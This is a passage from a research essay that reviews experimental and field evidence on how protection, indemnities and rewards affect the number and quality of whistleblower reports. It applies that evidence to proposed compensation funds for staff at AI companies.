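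*The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, a seminar summary of the research, estimates that a law that completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs would raise the number of complaints by 36.9%. This is an extrapolation from the effect of higher benefits, which soften the loss of a job but don't prevent it. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos ruled out the possibility that higher benefits had made workplaces more dangerous. They also found that the effects were concentrated in companies with poor employee relations, weak internal controls and weak monitoring, where retaliation is more likely. That is what one would expect if fear of dismissal had been keeping people quiet.

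According to the summary, the additional tips "have merit", so at least some of the extra complaints were true, but the share of all complaints that were true could still have fallen. Suppose 50 of every 100 complaints uncovered a violation before benefits rose, and only ten of the 37 extra complaints did afterwards. The regulator would find 60 violations instead of 50, but the success rate would drop from 50% to 44%. An agency that can inspect every site would welcome the change, but a journalist who has time to look into only one complaint in ten might not.

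Legal protection seems to have made workplaces safer as well as increasing complaints. Most American employers can dismiss staff at will, but between the 1970s and the 1990s, courts in many states adopted an exception that forbids dismissing workers for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation after an injury. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2024) compares states that adopted the exception at different times, and attributes 14% of the fall in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994 to its spread. This is reassuring about the quality of the complaints, because baseless ones would not have prevented deaths. However, the exception also covered injury claims, and employers may have improved safety mainly to avoid paying them.

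An inspector can check a complaint about an unguarded machine by looking at the machine, whatever the worker's motives. Many warnings about AI are harder to check, so any extra warnings might be of much lower quality without anyone being able to tell.

### A laboratory test of protection

In real workplaces, researchers cannot count undiscovered wrongdoing and often cannot tell which reports were false. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) avoided both problems by using a laboratory game in which the researchers could see all wrongdoing and check every report. The 648 participants, nearly all students at the University of Hamburg, played 30 rounds of this workplace game in changing groups of four, each with an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a third party.

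In each round the employer chose whether to break a rule. Breaking it earned the employer 50 points and cost the third party at least as much. The employee chose whether to ask the prosecutor to investigate. Employees decided in advance whether they would report if the employer broke the rule and whether they would report if not, so the researchers could directly measure willingness to make false reports. The prosecutor saw only whether the employee had reported. An investigation always revealed the truth, and a guilty employer paid a fine of 60 points. Finally, the employer could dismiss the employee, who would lose a wage of 40 points.

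Half of the employees were more productive than the outsider who would replace them, so employers had a business reason to keep them. The other half were less productive, so employers had a reason to dismiss them whatever they did. Each participant played under only one set of rules, which everyone knew. The table compares four of these sets of rules.

| When a report protects the employee from dismissal | More productive staff: report real / invented misconduct | Less productive staff: report real / invented misconduct | Share of reports that are true | Share of reports investigated |
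|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 64% / 14% | 76% / 23% | 71% | 93% |
| Always | 89% / 38% | 97% / 81% | 58% | 65% |
| If the prosecutor investigates | 81% / 27% | 90% / 72% | 54% | 79% |
| If the prosecutor confirms misconduct | 80% / 5% | 92% / 19% | 76% | 79% |

Protecting everyone who reported made employees much more willing to report real misconduct, but it increased false reports even more. Prosecutors became less responsive to reports, which outweighed the increase in truthful ones. They failed to detect 38% of actual misconduct, compared with 29% when employees had no protection. Protection did not deter employers either. Their rate of misconduct barely changed when they had a less productive employee (38% without protection and 39% with it), and the rise from 42% to 56% among other employers was not statistically significant.

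### Was it an indemnity or a reward?

For less productive employees, protection worked as a reward for reporting, even when the report was false. Without protection, employers dismissed 97% of the less productive employees who stayed silent. Under the new rule, a less productive employee who made a false report kept a job they would almost certainly have lost otherwise. This may help explain why 81% of them were willing to accuse an innocent employer.

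More productive employees are a better guide to the effect of an indemnity, because protection removed their loss from speaking and gave them almost nothing else. Employers kept 99% of those who stayed silent, but without protection they dismissed 30% of those who reported, even though the replacement was worth 10 points less to them. Protection still raised the share willing to make a false report from 14% to 38%. Without protection, these employees were 4.6 times as likely to report when there was misconduct as when there was none. Protection reduced that ratio to 2.3, which made their reports considerably weaker evidence of misconduct.

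The more productive employees' false reports are hard to explain, since they had little to gain. In an earlier version of the paper, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2018) looked at the 44 people who had been more productive employees with an innocent employer. Sixteen never made a false report and ten always did. The ten were noticeably more averse to risk, and may have reported to protect themselves against dismissal, even though it hardly ever happened. This explanation is tentative because the group is so small, but it fits the fact that a false report in the game cost the employee nothing.

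The researchers then made less productive employees as valuable as their replacements, so that employers no longer had a business reason to dismiss anyone. Without protection, about half of the employees reported real misconduct and 5% or 6% reported invented misconduct. With protection, more than 90% reported real misconduct, but 61% of the less productive employees and 48% of the others made false reports. Prosecutors again investigated a smaller share of reports, down from 94% to 65%. This time, misconduct by employers with less productive staff fell from 50% to 32%.

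These rates of false reporting are probably far higher than in a real workplace, as Mechtenberg and her co-authors acknowledge. Outside the laboratory, people who make false reports can damage their job prospects or their standing with colleagues. In the worked example's terms, the experiment resembles fully repaying someone who has nothing else to lose, whereas a named critic of an AI company has usually lost much besides money.

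A fund that repays unvested equity risks attracting warnings from less productive employees. An AI employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work will lose that equity anyway, but might get a donor to replace it by issuing a warning first. The payment, meant to cover a loss caused by the warning, would then be a reward for issuing it.

### Why prosecutors stopped listening

Much of the prosecutors' reluctance was reasonable. A prosecutor lost 10 points for investigating a guilty employer, 20 for investigating an innocent one, 20 for ignoring a guilty one, and none for ignoring an innocent one. If a fraction *p* of reports are true, a prosecutor loses an average of 20 − 10*p* points by investigating a report and 20*p* by ignoring it, so investigating is worthwhile only if more than two thirds of reports are true. The share of true reports was 71% without protection and fell to 58% when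 every report brought protection.

A prosecutor who cared about the third party should have been willing to investigate less credible reports. Mechtenberg and her co-authors calculated in the 2018 version that, even with 58% of reports true, a prosecutor should investigate if they gave the third party's losses at least 22% of the weight they gave their own. At the end of the session, participants could split 100 points with a stranger. Those who offered more had also been more likely to investigate reports when every report brought protection. So how much listeners discount a warning may depend on how much they mind missing a real danger, as well as on how honest they think the speaker is.

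But false reports do not fully explain why prosecutors investigated less often when whistleblowers had protection. When employees received protection only if the prosecutor confirmed misconduct, they had no reason to lie, and 76% of reports were true, compared with 71% without any protection. Both figures are above the two thirds at which investigating becomes worthwhile. Yet prosecutors trusted the reports less when employees had this protection, investigating only 79% of them, compared with 93% without protection. Mechtenberg and her co-authors suggest that prosecutors may underestimate how informative reports are when they know that whistleblowers have protection.

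If the public reacts the same way, a carefully designed indemnity for AI whistleblowers could attract only sincere people and still make audiences doubt them. The prosecutors in Hamburg played many rounds and learned the result of each one, so they had some chance to correct the mistake. Newspaper readers get far fewer chances to find out which AI whistleblowers were right.

### When every report leads to an investigation

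Another experiment at the Hamburg laboratory, with 147 students, shows what can happen if the authorities do not become more sceptical. A manager could embezzle money at a third party's expense, and an employee could report the manager. Every report led automatically to an investigation. Before the investigation, the manager could either entrust money to the employee, which tripled its value, or take up to 30 points from the employee.

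In one version of the experiment, employees had immunity, meaning that the manager could not take anything from an employee who had reported. This is close to a pure indemnity, because it guaranteed that reporting would not leave the employee with less than they started with. Willingness to report real embezzlement rose from 72% to 87%, and willingness to make a false report rose from 13% to 31%. Embezzlement fell from 41% to 24%. Protection therefore deterred wrongdoing in this setting, where managers knew that a report would always have consequences. Claim quality still got worse, as it had in the main comparison by Mechtenberg and her co-authors.

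Combining immunity with anonymity strengthened both effects. Anonymity meant that the manager did not learn of a report until after deciding whether to cooperate. Embezzlement fell to 8% and employees reported every case of it, but 54% of employees were also willing to accuse an innocent manager. Only about one report in seven was true, partly because so little embezzlement remained to report. The share of true reports can thus fall because protection has reduced wrongdoing, and a regulator who looked only at that share would wrongly conclude that protection had failed.

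Some of these effects may be due to experience, because participants always played eight rounds without immunity before eight rounds with it. Because investigations were automatic, the experiment also leaves out the listener's judgement, which is the main difficulty for a warning about AI. Regulators could promise to investigate every disclosure from an AI company, but nobody can make the public take every one seriously.

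The experiment also measured how protecting whistleblowers affected managers' trust in employees. Managers entrusted employees with money 34% of the time when employees had anonymity alone, but only 17% of the time when they also had immunity. Immunity without anonymity had no significant effect on trust. Managers tended to trust employees more after getting away with embezzlement, apparently because they took silence as a sign of loyalty. Trust most likely fell because embezzlement had nearly disappeared, which left employees little chance to show loyalty in this way. Managers were also wrong to rely on silence, since employees who had kept quiet were no more likely to return a profit on the money.

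An AI company might respond similarly to an indemnity fund by telling fewer people about unsettling test results. Insiders would then be freer to speak but have less to report. Little would be lost if the habit of rewarding silence disappeared, but safety researchers need colleagues to share information with them.

### Agreements that forbid speech

A non-disclosure or non-disparagement agreement penalises speaking out without changing what anyone knows. Evidence about its effects is especially relevant to AI because OpenAI tied departing employees' equity to such a promise. The penalty applies to true criticism as well as false, so it resembles the fixed loss in the worked example. Cancelling the agreement could therefore bring forward some people with weak claims along with those who have strong ones.

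Cancelling the agreement removes a deterrent to all critics, whether their claims are true or false. Defamation law still applies, and it mainly deters people who make false statements of fact. Paying people who break the agreement could remove both deterrents if a fund promised to cover whatever a court awarded the company.

Silence can also harm people other than those who stay silent. *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide* concluded that workplaces become less safe when fear of immigration enforcement deters workers from complaining. Money cannot fully compensate those workers for what they fear losing. If an agreement to stay silent is tied to equity, a donor could at least replace the equity, but the payment would not release anyone from a promise they felt bound to keep.

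OpenAI's reversal in May 2024 lowered the cost of speaking for hundreds of people, but soon afterwards few of them had reported even being released. This is weak evidence either way, since many may have had nothing they wanted to criticise.

### Larger sums and less checkable claims

In Mechtenberg and her co-authors' experiment, a job was worth about €2.70 in any round that counted towards payment. Kokotajlo expected to lose $1.7 million. None of the studies varied a loss anywhere near that large, so they can't show how many AI staff an indemnity would bring forward. A large loss probably holds back more sincere people than a small one does, but also more people with trivial complaints or mild grudges, so repaying it would bring forward more of both.

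Large holdings in a private company are also hard to value. An unemployed worker knows roughly what the benefit will be, and that it is less than the lost wage. But if a donor replaces a whistleblower's lost equity at the price of the last tender offer and the shares later fall, the whistleblower may end up better off than colleagues who stayed and kept quiet. An employee who expected the shares to fall could find the offer attractive for that reason.

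How well investigators can check a claim may matter more than the amount of compensation. In one test in the 2018 version of the Hamburg paper, employees again received protection only if the prosecutor confirmed misconduct, but investigations now missed 30% of it. Employees were slightly less willing to report real misconduct, though the difference was not statistically significant. But employers broke the rule more often, with the rate rising from 20% to 32% among those with less productive staff and from 46% to 65% among the others.

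Many warnings about AI could not be confirmed by any investigation when the whistleblower speaks. A fund that paid only for confirmed claims could cover a researcher who revealed that a company had skipped a safety test, but it would have to refuse one who resigned, as Kokotajlo did, after losing confidence in how the company would behave in future. To cover that person, the fund would have to pay without confirmation, the rule that produced the most false reports in the experiment.

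## Do payments crowd out the wish to do right?

Unemployment benefits and protection from dismissal reduce what employees lose by speaking out, but they don't look much like payment for doing so. A compensation fund would pay people because they had spoken out, which could change their motives. Economists and psychologists call it crowding out when an offer of money weakens someone's moral or social motivation. If this happened at AI companies, compensation might discourage some of the most conscientious employees from speaking out while attracting others who care more about money.

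An offer of money can turn a moral question into a financial one. An employee who had been asking whether it was right to stay silent may start asking whether the payment is worth the risk. A small payment can do more harm than no payment, because it prompts this calculation and may also seem insulting. Payment can also make speaking out look less admirable, since other people can't tell whether the whistleblower acted for the public or for the money.

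### How payment blurs motives

Bénabou and Tirole (2006) modeled this last effect in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*. In their model, each person decides how much to do for a good cause. People care about the cause, value any money on offer, and want to look generous and not greedy. They differ in how much they care about the cause and about money, but observers see only what each person does.

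The observer can be the person's own future self. People remember what they did better than why they did it, and judge their own character partly by their past actions. So even a payment that nobody else knew about could weaken someone's motivation.

Payment makes effort weaker evidence of concern for a cause, because people who do more may simply want the money more. Suppose that concern for the cause and desire for money are unrelated, that *y* is the payment for each unit of effort, and that *s* is the spread in people's desire for money divided by the spread in their concern for the cause. When someone does more than expected, observers attribute a share 1/(1 + *y*²*s*²) of the difference to concern for the cause, which is all of it when there is no payment.

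The table gives an invented example in which *s* is 0.2. Concern for the cause leads the average person to do 4 units of work, and each unit of payment adds one more unit. The wish to look caring adds 20 units when observers give full credit, and proportionally less when they give less credit.

| Payment | Credit that observers give | Work done for the cause | Work done for money | Work done for image | Total |
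|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 4 | 0 | 20 | 24 |
| 5 | 50% | 4 | 5 | 10 | 19 |
| 10 | 20% | 4 | 10 | 4 | 18 |
| 15 | 10% | 4 | 15 | 2 | 21 |
| 20 | 6% | 4 | 20 | 1 | 25 |

People paid between about 2 and 18 do less than they would have done unpaid. They care about the cause just as much, but they have less to gain from being seen to help. A large enough payment makes up for this.

In the model, payment also changes who takes part. It draws in people who want the money and can drive away some who are more public-spirited. Bénabou and Tirole cite a 1973 study by William Upton in which payment attracted new blood donors but reduced donations from people who had regularly given for free. For whistleblowing, a change in who comes forward could matter more than a change in how many do, because listeners want to know what sort of person is speaking.

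### Where a payment starts to look greedy

Observers in the model may also think badly of greed. An act that costs a person money suggests that they don't care much about money, but the same act suggests the opposite once it becomes profitable. Bénabou and Tirole call this switch "signal reversal" and show that it can sharply reduce participation. It occurs when the payment equals the value of what a person gives up by taking part, which may be a large sum.

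For a whistleblower, that point is where an indemnity becomes a reward. In the worked example, repaying all $2 million of the equity still leaves the whistleblower with a loss, so it shouldn't make them look greedy, but a payment of $3 million might.

The model also provides an argument for indemnities. Because *y* is squared in the formula, a loss obscures people's concern for the cause as much as a gain of the same size. A person who gives up $2 million may be deeply worried about a danger, or may be so rich that they hardly notice the loss. Observers can judge moral concern most clearly when an act neither costs money nor earns it. Kokotajlo's estimate that his equity made up about 85% of his family's wealth was informative partly because it ruled out the possibility that he was too rich to notice the loss.

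This advantage is limited when people can only speak or stay silent. Repaying the loss makes it clearer that those who speak do so out of concern, but it also means that less concern is enough to make someone speak. This may violate Spence's separating condition, which requires that people without the claimed quality be unwilling to send the signal.

Public admiration, like payment, can make motives harder to judge. If some people want admiration more than others, observers begin to suspect that good deeds are for show. An AI whistleblower hailed as a hero on social media could face this suspicion even if unpaid.

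### Blood donors and charity collectors

The British social researcher Richard Titmuss argued in 1970 that paying blood donors could reduce the supply of blood. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini later found similar effects in other settings. In one study, Israeli pupils collecting for charity raised about a third less when offered 1% of the takings than unpaid pupils did. Pupils offered 10% did better, but still raised slightly less than the unpaid ones. In another study, parents picked up their children late more often after day-care centres began fining them for it.

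Bénabou and Tirole also describe an experiment by Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson, who asked 238 people whether they would join a blood donor programme. An offer of about $7 reduced the share of women who agreed from 52% to 30%. When women could give the money to a cancer charity, 53% agreed. Among men, the offer raised the share from 28% to 37%, though this could have been due to chance. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that women cared more than men about appearing compassionate, which would explain why fewer women agreed when offered money and why the charity option reversed the drop.

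Larger trials with real donations found otherwise. Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim examined nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives and ran a field experiment. Incentives brought in more donations, and more valuable incentives had a larger effect, although many of the extra donors had switched from nearby drives that offered nothing. The share of donors who were ineligible to give blood did not rise. That result is encouraging for whistleblowing, but listeners often can't test a warning about AI the way a blood service can test donated blood.

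### Rewards that people cannot collect

The best-known evidence that rewards can discourage whistleblowers is Berger, Perreault and Wainberg's *Hijacking the Moral Imperative* (2017). The participants were 166 graduate accounting students, according to ASIS International's *Whistleblowing* (2018). They read about a fraud by an employee's superior and judged how likely the employee was to report it.

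The students thought reporting was more likely when a reward was payable. But many reward programmes pay only for cases above a minimum size. The US tax authority, for example, pays its main awards only if at least $2 million is in dispute. When the fraud in the story fell below the minimum, the students thought prompt reporting was less likely than if no programme had existed. They also thought the whistleblower was more likely to wait for the fraud to grow, according to *Study says financial awards can actually discourage whistleblowers from reporting fraud* (2017), a press release from Florida Atlantic University. Wainberg described this as a "hijacking of the moral decision frame by the financial incentives".

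The experiment found that a programme may discourage reporting by people it will not pay, but it did not find that payment itself makes people less likely to report. An AI compensation fund could have this effect if it covered only some companies or some kinds of warning. An employee whose concern fell outside the rules might conclude that the concern wasn't important enough, or might resent taking a risk unpaid while others were compensated.

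The students in Berger and her co-authors' study may also have predicted wrongly because they were judging what somebody else would do. Chicago Booth Review's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* describes surveys by Dungan, Young and Waytz in which concern for others and loyalty were the key influences on whistleblowing. Participants consistently misjudged how important these were and expected organisational factors to matter more than they did. The students may likewise have given too much weight to the reward programme.

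### Money from an employer that people fear

Guthrie and Taylor (2017), in *Whistleblowing on Fraud for Pay*, asked 295 American adults how likely they would be to report a fraud inside their organisation. They varied whether the organisation offered money and whether the threat of retaliation was high or low. People were more willing to report when the threat was low, because they trusted the organisation more. Offering money increased that trust and so made people more willing to report, but only when the threat was low.

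When the threat of retaliation was high, offering money made no significant difference to trust overall. Among people offered money under high threat, those with mainly moral or personal motives trusted the organisation less than those who cared more about external rewards. The first group may have found it insincere for an employer to offer payment while leaving them exposed to retaliation.

Carrier Management (2015), describing an earlier version of the research, reported that people who had already been offered money became more willing to report when the offer increased. Taylor thought the first offer had led them to treat reporting as an economic decision. She advised companies to focus on protection from retaliation, because employees who found a payment too small might not report at all.

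These findings apply most directly to companies that pay their own staff for internal reports. A donor who repays an AI whistleblower isn't the one threatening them, so the offer is less likely to seem hypocritical. But a donor usually can't stop the retaliation either, and an employee may have little reason to trust a fund that has never paid anyone.

### When rewards increased reporting

Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, found that rewards greatly increased reporting in a laboratory game played for real money by 471 participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Some played members of small firms, each with a manager and two employees, and others played members of the public. A manager could break the law to increase the firm's funds, which also benefited the employees but cost every member of the public money. Employees decided in advance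 whether to report a manager who broke the law.

Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2017), an earlier draft, sets out the payoffs. Reporting cost an employee 5 units, worth $2.50. In the versions with a reward, the employee received 10 units and so ended up 5 ahead. The researchers also varied whether members of the public knew that the lawbreaking harmed them, and whether they could send whistleblowers a smiling or frowning face.

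| Conditions | Willing to report without a reward | Willing to report with a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Public unaware of harm, cannot send messages | 19% | 59% |
| Public unaware of harm, can send messages | 9% | 40% |
| Public aware of harm, cannot send messages | 23% | 21% |
| Public aware of harm, can send messages | 18% | 57% |

Rewards greatly increased willingness to report in three of the four settings. They worked better when the public knew about the harm and could judge the whistleblower. If rewards had damaged the whistleblower's image, they should have worked less well there.

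The public did not punish paid whistleblowers either. When people knew they had been harmed, 39% sent a smiling face to unpaid whistleblowers and 63% to paid ones, although this difference could be due to chance. No one sent a frowning face to a paid whistleblower. Butler and her colleagues suggest that the public may take a reward as a sign that reporting is the right thing to do. A payment from private donors would carry less authority than an official reward, especially if the donors were known critics of AI companies.

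This approval is weak evidence about credibility. Employees in the game could report only real lawbreaking, so the public never had to decide whether to believe a whistleblower.

Rewards made no difference, however, when the public knew about the harm but could not send messages. Butler and her colleagues offer two tentative explanations. Employees may have had stronger moral motives when the victims knew about the harm, and the reward may have displaced those motives. Or employees may have wanted to prove to themselves that they were loyal to the firm, and turning down money made the proof stronger. The game had only 206 employees across eight versions, so this result could also be due to chance.

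### Being paid to harm colleagues

The clearest evidence of crowding out comes from a field experiment in *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing* (Fiorin, 2021) with 2,040 employees of the Afghan Ministry of Education at 151 schools, where absence from work was a serious problem. Fiorin asked them by phone, in confidence, whether colleagues had been absent, and offered some of them money for each absent colleague they reported. Some were also told that the ministry might punish the absentees, while others were guaranteed that it would never see their answers.

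The offer of money cut the share of employees who reported anyone from 15.2% to 10.4% when punishment was possible. The same offer raised the share from 6.4% to 12.1% when punishment was not possible, so the size of the payment can't explain the fall. The offer also didn't make employees think that reporting was riskier.

In a later survey, 58% thought unpaid reporting was right, but 69% had reservations about paid reporting, mostly because they considered it immoral to inform on others for a reward. Money reduced reporting only in schools where most employees opposed paying for it. Fiorin concludes that many employees shared the government's wish to reduce absence but disliked being paid to harm their colleagues.

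The reports employees did make were equally accurate with and without payment. Employees were three times as likely to report colleagues who had been missing during surprise inspections as colleagues who had been present. So crowding out reduced the number of reports without making them less reliable, at least when they concerned a simple fact that several people could observe.

### Why the results conflict

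The experiments asked people to harm different targets. In Butler and her colleagues' game, the target was a manager who had broken the law at the public's expense. In the Afghanistan experiment, it was a colleague in what was often a small, close community. AI whistleblowers usually accuse a company's leaders, which is closer to the game. But a warning that lowers the company's value also costs colleagues money, some of whom may be friends, so accepting payment could feel like profiting at their expense.

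In the game, the prospect of public judgement tended to discourage reporting when the public did not know about the harm. Rewards still increased reporting in that setting, from 9% to 40%. Many warnings about AI concern dangers that have not yet caused visible damage, so an AI whistleblower might reasonably expect less public gratitude than someone who exposes a poisoned water supply.

Small payments may also work differently from large ones. Bénabou and Tirole's model and Gneezy and Rustichini's experiment with charity collectors both suggest that a token payment can be worse than none, although Fiorin's results show that size isn't the only explanation. If a fund had offered Kokotajlo $20,000 for a loss of $1.7 million, he might have seen it as either a kind gesture or a very low valuation of what he had done. None of these experiments involved sums that could change a person's life, so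 they can't show how large an offer to an AI researcher would have to be to outweigh any loss of moral motivation.

### What motivates real whistleblowers

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied 30 real cases, drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers published by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American whistleblower organisation. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. For each one, they compared interviews and news reports to judge what had motivated the whistleblower.

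| Motive | Cases where it was clearly present |
|---|---|
| Moral concern | 87% |
| A grudge | 33% |
| Money | 27% |
| Protection or anonymity | 27% |
| Social status | 3% |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because many people had several motives. At least a third had a grudge, yet Beri and Baker found no case in which moral concern was clearly absent. The worked example about the 200 staff put people with grudges and people with real concerns in separate groups, but many whistleblowers seem to have both. So a company does not show that a critic is insincere by revealing the critic's grudge.

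Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and at least 13% received death threats. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43% to 57% and helped those of 17% to 30%, so a fund could not assume that every whistleblower's career had suffered.

Only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them, so the low figure for money doesn't show that rewards are ineffective. Beri and Baker describe the evidence on crowding out as conflicting, but they judge that rewards do more good than harm and propose them for AI.

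Beri and Baker's sample is small, mostly American and biased towards famous cases, and it includes only people whose reports succeeded. Journalists may also prefer stories about principled whistleblowers. Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several accounts of each case, but they could not study people who privately considered speaking out and stayed silent.

### Moral motives where money was available

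In *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010) identified 42 whistleblowers behind 17 successful federal fraud cases and interviewed 26 of them. These whistleblowers could receive large rewards because American law entitled them to a share of the money the government recovered, usually 15% to 25%.

All 26 said the reward had not motivated them to join the lawsuit. Eleven cited their integrity, seven public safety or altruism, seven justice, and five a fear of taking the blame for the fraud. Only six had set out to use the law that provides the rewards. Most of the others had consulted a lawyer about something else, such as unfair treatment at work, or had followed the advice of family or friends. Of the 22 who worked for the company they accused, 18 had first tried to solve the problem internally.

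The interviewees had good reasons to play down the money, as Kesselheim and his colleagues acknowledge. The interviews took place after the cases had ended, when people may have remembered their motives as nobler than they were. The sample also can't show whether the reward put anyone off, because it excludes people who stayed silent for fear of looking greedy. But the interviews suggest that the prospect of a reward doesn't displace moral motives in everyone.

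After tax and legal fees, the whistleblowers received between $100,000 and $42 million, with a median of $3 million, but most thought this was small compared with the time they had spent and the damage to their careers. Cases took almost five years on average, at least eight of the 22 insiders suffered financial ruin during them, and only two still worked in the industry afterwards. One thought that if she had stayed and taken stock options, she "would've been worth a lot more".

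For her, the reward was in effect late and partial compensation for what she had lost. A newspaper might describe a payment of several million dollars as a windfall without considering what the whistleblower would have earned by staying. AI staff are especially likely to be misunderstood in this way, because the equity they forfeit can be worth more than most people earn in a lifetime.

### Would an indemnity crowd out moral motives too?

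An indemnity that repays only what a whistleblower lost should do less damage than a reward. It leaves no profit that could make the whistleblower look greedy, and it seems less like paying someone to harm their colleagues. If the company has already attached money to the decision to speak out, as OpenAI did with its clawback, the indemnity also wouldn't be what turned a moral decision into a financial one.

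But Beth Barnes's account suggests that some employees may not be thinking about money. An offer of compensation might lead them to work out what they stand to lose and notice that the fund would not cover all of it.

How a payment affects a whistleblower's image depends on what other people believe the whistleblower has lost. Outsiders can see a payment of $2 million much more easily than a damaged career or a lost friendship, and they may disagree about what private shares are worth. So some will think a whistleblower has made a profit when the payment has not covered the loss. A whistleblower who expects this reaction may be reluctant to accept the money or to speak at all.

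None of these whistleblowing experiments tested a payment that exactly covered the whistleblower's loss. Employees in Butler and her colleagues' game ended up either 5 units worse off or 5 units better off, and a payment of exactly 5 units would have let them break even. Researchers could also give two groups the same sum, calling it compensation for one and a reward for the other, to find out whether people respond to the amount or to its description.

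The closest evidence comes from the studies of immunity in the laboratory and of unemployment benefits. Both measures reduced people's losses from reporting and increased reporting. If they crowded out any moral motivation, the smaller losses more than made up for it. But neither measure involved a cheque from a donor, which might feel more like payment for a service.

Crowding out would have to be severe to defeat the purpose of a partial indemnity. In the worked example, repaying half of the equity raised the number of real warnings from 15 to 25. The offer would have to deter more than ten of those 25 people for the public to hear fewer real warnings than it would without compensation. The remaining warnings would be no less credible.

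Full repayment, which produced 35 real warnings and 80 unfounded ones, leaves less room for error. If the offer put off one in five of the people with real concerns and nobody else, 28 real warnings would remain, and the share of warnings that were real would fall from 30% to 26%. Most of the damage to credibility would still come from the people full repayment attracted rather than those it put off.

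## Do whistleblower reward programmes attract worse claims?

The American government has offered whistleblowers money since the Civil War, so its records are a good place to check whether money attracts poor claims. Its rewards should tempt people with weak claims more than an indemnity would. But the main programmes pay only after officials or courts have tested a claim, which puts off some of those people. Any lesson for AI whistleblowers depends on separating the effect of the money from that of the testing.

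### How the SEC pays

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, has run a reward programme since 2011. Anyone can send it a tip about a breach of securities law. To earn an award, a person must volunteer original information that leads to a successful enforcement action with more than $1 million in financial sanctions. The award is between 10% and 30% of what the SEC collects, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

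SEC staff decide which tips to pursue, and a whistleblower cannot take a case forward alone. Once a case has ended, people who think they contributed apply for an award, and the SEC checks whether its investigators used their information. In one case in fiscal year 2025, the SEC granted an award but paid nothing because it had collected no money from the wrongdoer.

The SEC may pay more to someone who reported the problem inside the company before going to the SEC, and less to someone who delayed or took part in the wrongdoing. In fiscal year 2025 it cut eight awards for delay and four because the whistleblower had joined in the misconduct or profited from it. Anyone who wants an award must declare under penalty of perjury that their information is true to the best of their knowledge. The SEC can permanently bar people who make three or more frivolous applications for awards, and it barred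 five people that year.

### How the False Claims Act pays

The other main programme covers fraud against the government. Under the False Claims Act of 1863, a private person can sue a company on the government's behalf (a qui tam suit). A company that loses owes three times the government's loss, plus penalties.

Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, describe how a suit proceeds. The whistleblower files in secret, and the Justice Department investigates without telling the company. Most cases stay secret for about two years, and a court can dismiss the case if the whistleblower discusses it publicly during that time. If the department then decides to take part, a successful whistleblower keeps 15% to 25% of the money recovered. If it declines, the whistleblower can carry on alone and keep 25% to 30%.

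Several people can therefore reject a weak claim before anyone earns money from it. Lawyers who work for a share of the award have little reason to accept a hopeless case. The Act bars suits that copy an earlier one or repeat allegations that are already public. The department can also ask a court to dismiss a suit. Morgan Lewis' *Commercial Litigation Branch Head Outlines DOJ Enforcement Priorities, Reinforces (c)(2)(a) Dismissal Authority* (2026) reports that a senior official promised in January 2026 to make renewed use of that power.

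### Tips and awards at the SEC

The SEC pays very few of the people who send it tips. The table combines the SEC's 2025 report, its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), and that year's tip count from Phillips & Cohen, a law firm that represents whistleblowers.

| Fiscal year | Tips from whistleblowers | Tips from two repeat filers | People paid | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
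| 2024 | About 24,980 | Over 14,000 | 47 | Over $255 million |
| 2025 | About 27,000 | About 12,000 | 48 | Over $60 million |

The same two people account for the third column in both years. In 2025 they together sent about 33 tips a day. Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out* reports that they sent about 7,000 in 2023. Everyone else sent about 11,000 in both 2023 and 2024, so the jump in the 2024 total came from these two people. In 2025 the total rose by only 8%, but tips from everyone else rose by more than a third, to about 15,000. The totals were therefore a misleading measure of how insiders respond to rewards in both years.

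In 2025 the SEC paid one person for roughly every 560 tips. It would be a mistake to conclude that the other tips were false. A tip can be true and still earn nothing, because:

- the sanctions came to less than $1 million, or the SEC could not collect them;
- the SEC already had the information from someone else;
- the conduct was harmful but legal, or was another agency's responsibility;
- the SEC had more urgent cases.

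The last reason must account for many tips. The SEC received 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals of all kinds in fiscal year 2025, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). The SEC (2026) announced that it filed only 348 enforcement actions the following year, including 113 follow-on proceedings based on earlier convictions or court orders. Even if every tip had been true, the SEC could have acted on only a small fraction.

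Awards also arrive years after the tips that earned them, so dividing one year's awards by the same year's tips compares different groups of people. Award decisions are erratic too. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* counted 24 claims for awards in the last three months of 2025, and the SEC denied them all. Yet Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, reports that the SEC made 65 awards over the full fiscal year, worth more than $158 million. It is implausible that the quality of tips collapsed and recovered within months.

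The SEC's decisions on award applications are no better a guide, because anyone can apply once a case is over, including people whose tips never reached the investigators. In fiscal year 2025 the SEC paid 48 people and refused 275, a success rate of about one in seven. A refusal often means only that the applicant did not help to win that particular case.

We can't tell from the SEC's figures whether rewards lower the quality of claims. The figures do show that tips are so easy to send that two people can produce nearly half of them, but someone who resigns from an AI company to warn the public can do so only once or twice.

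### Who files False Claims Act suits

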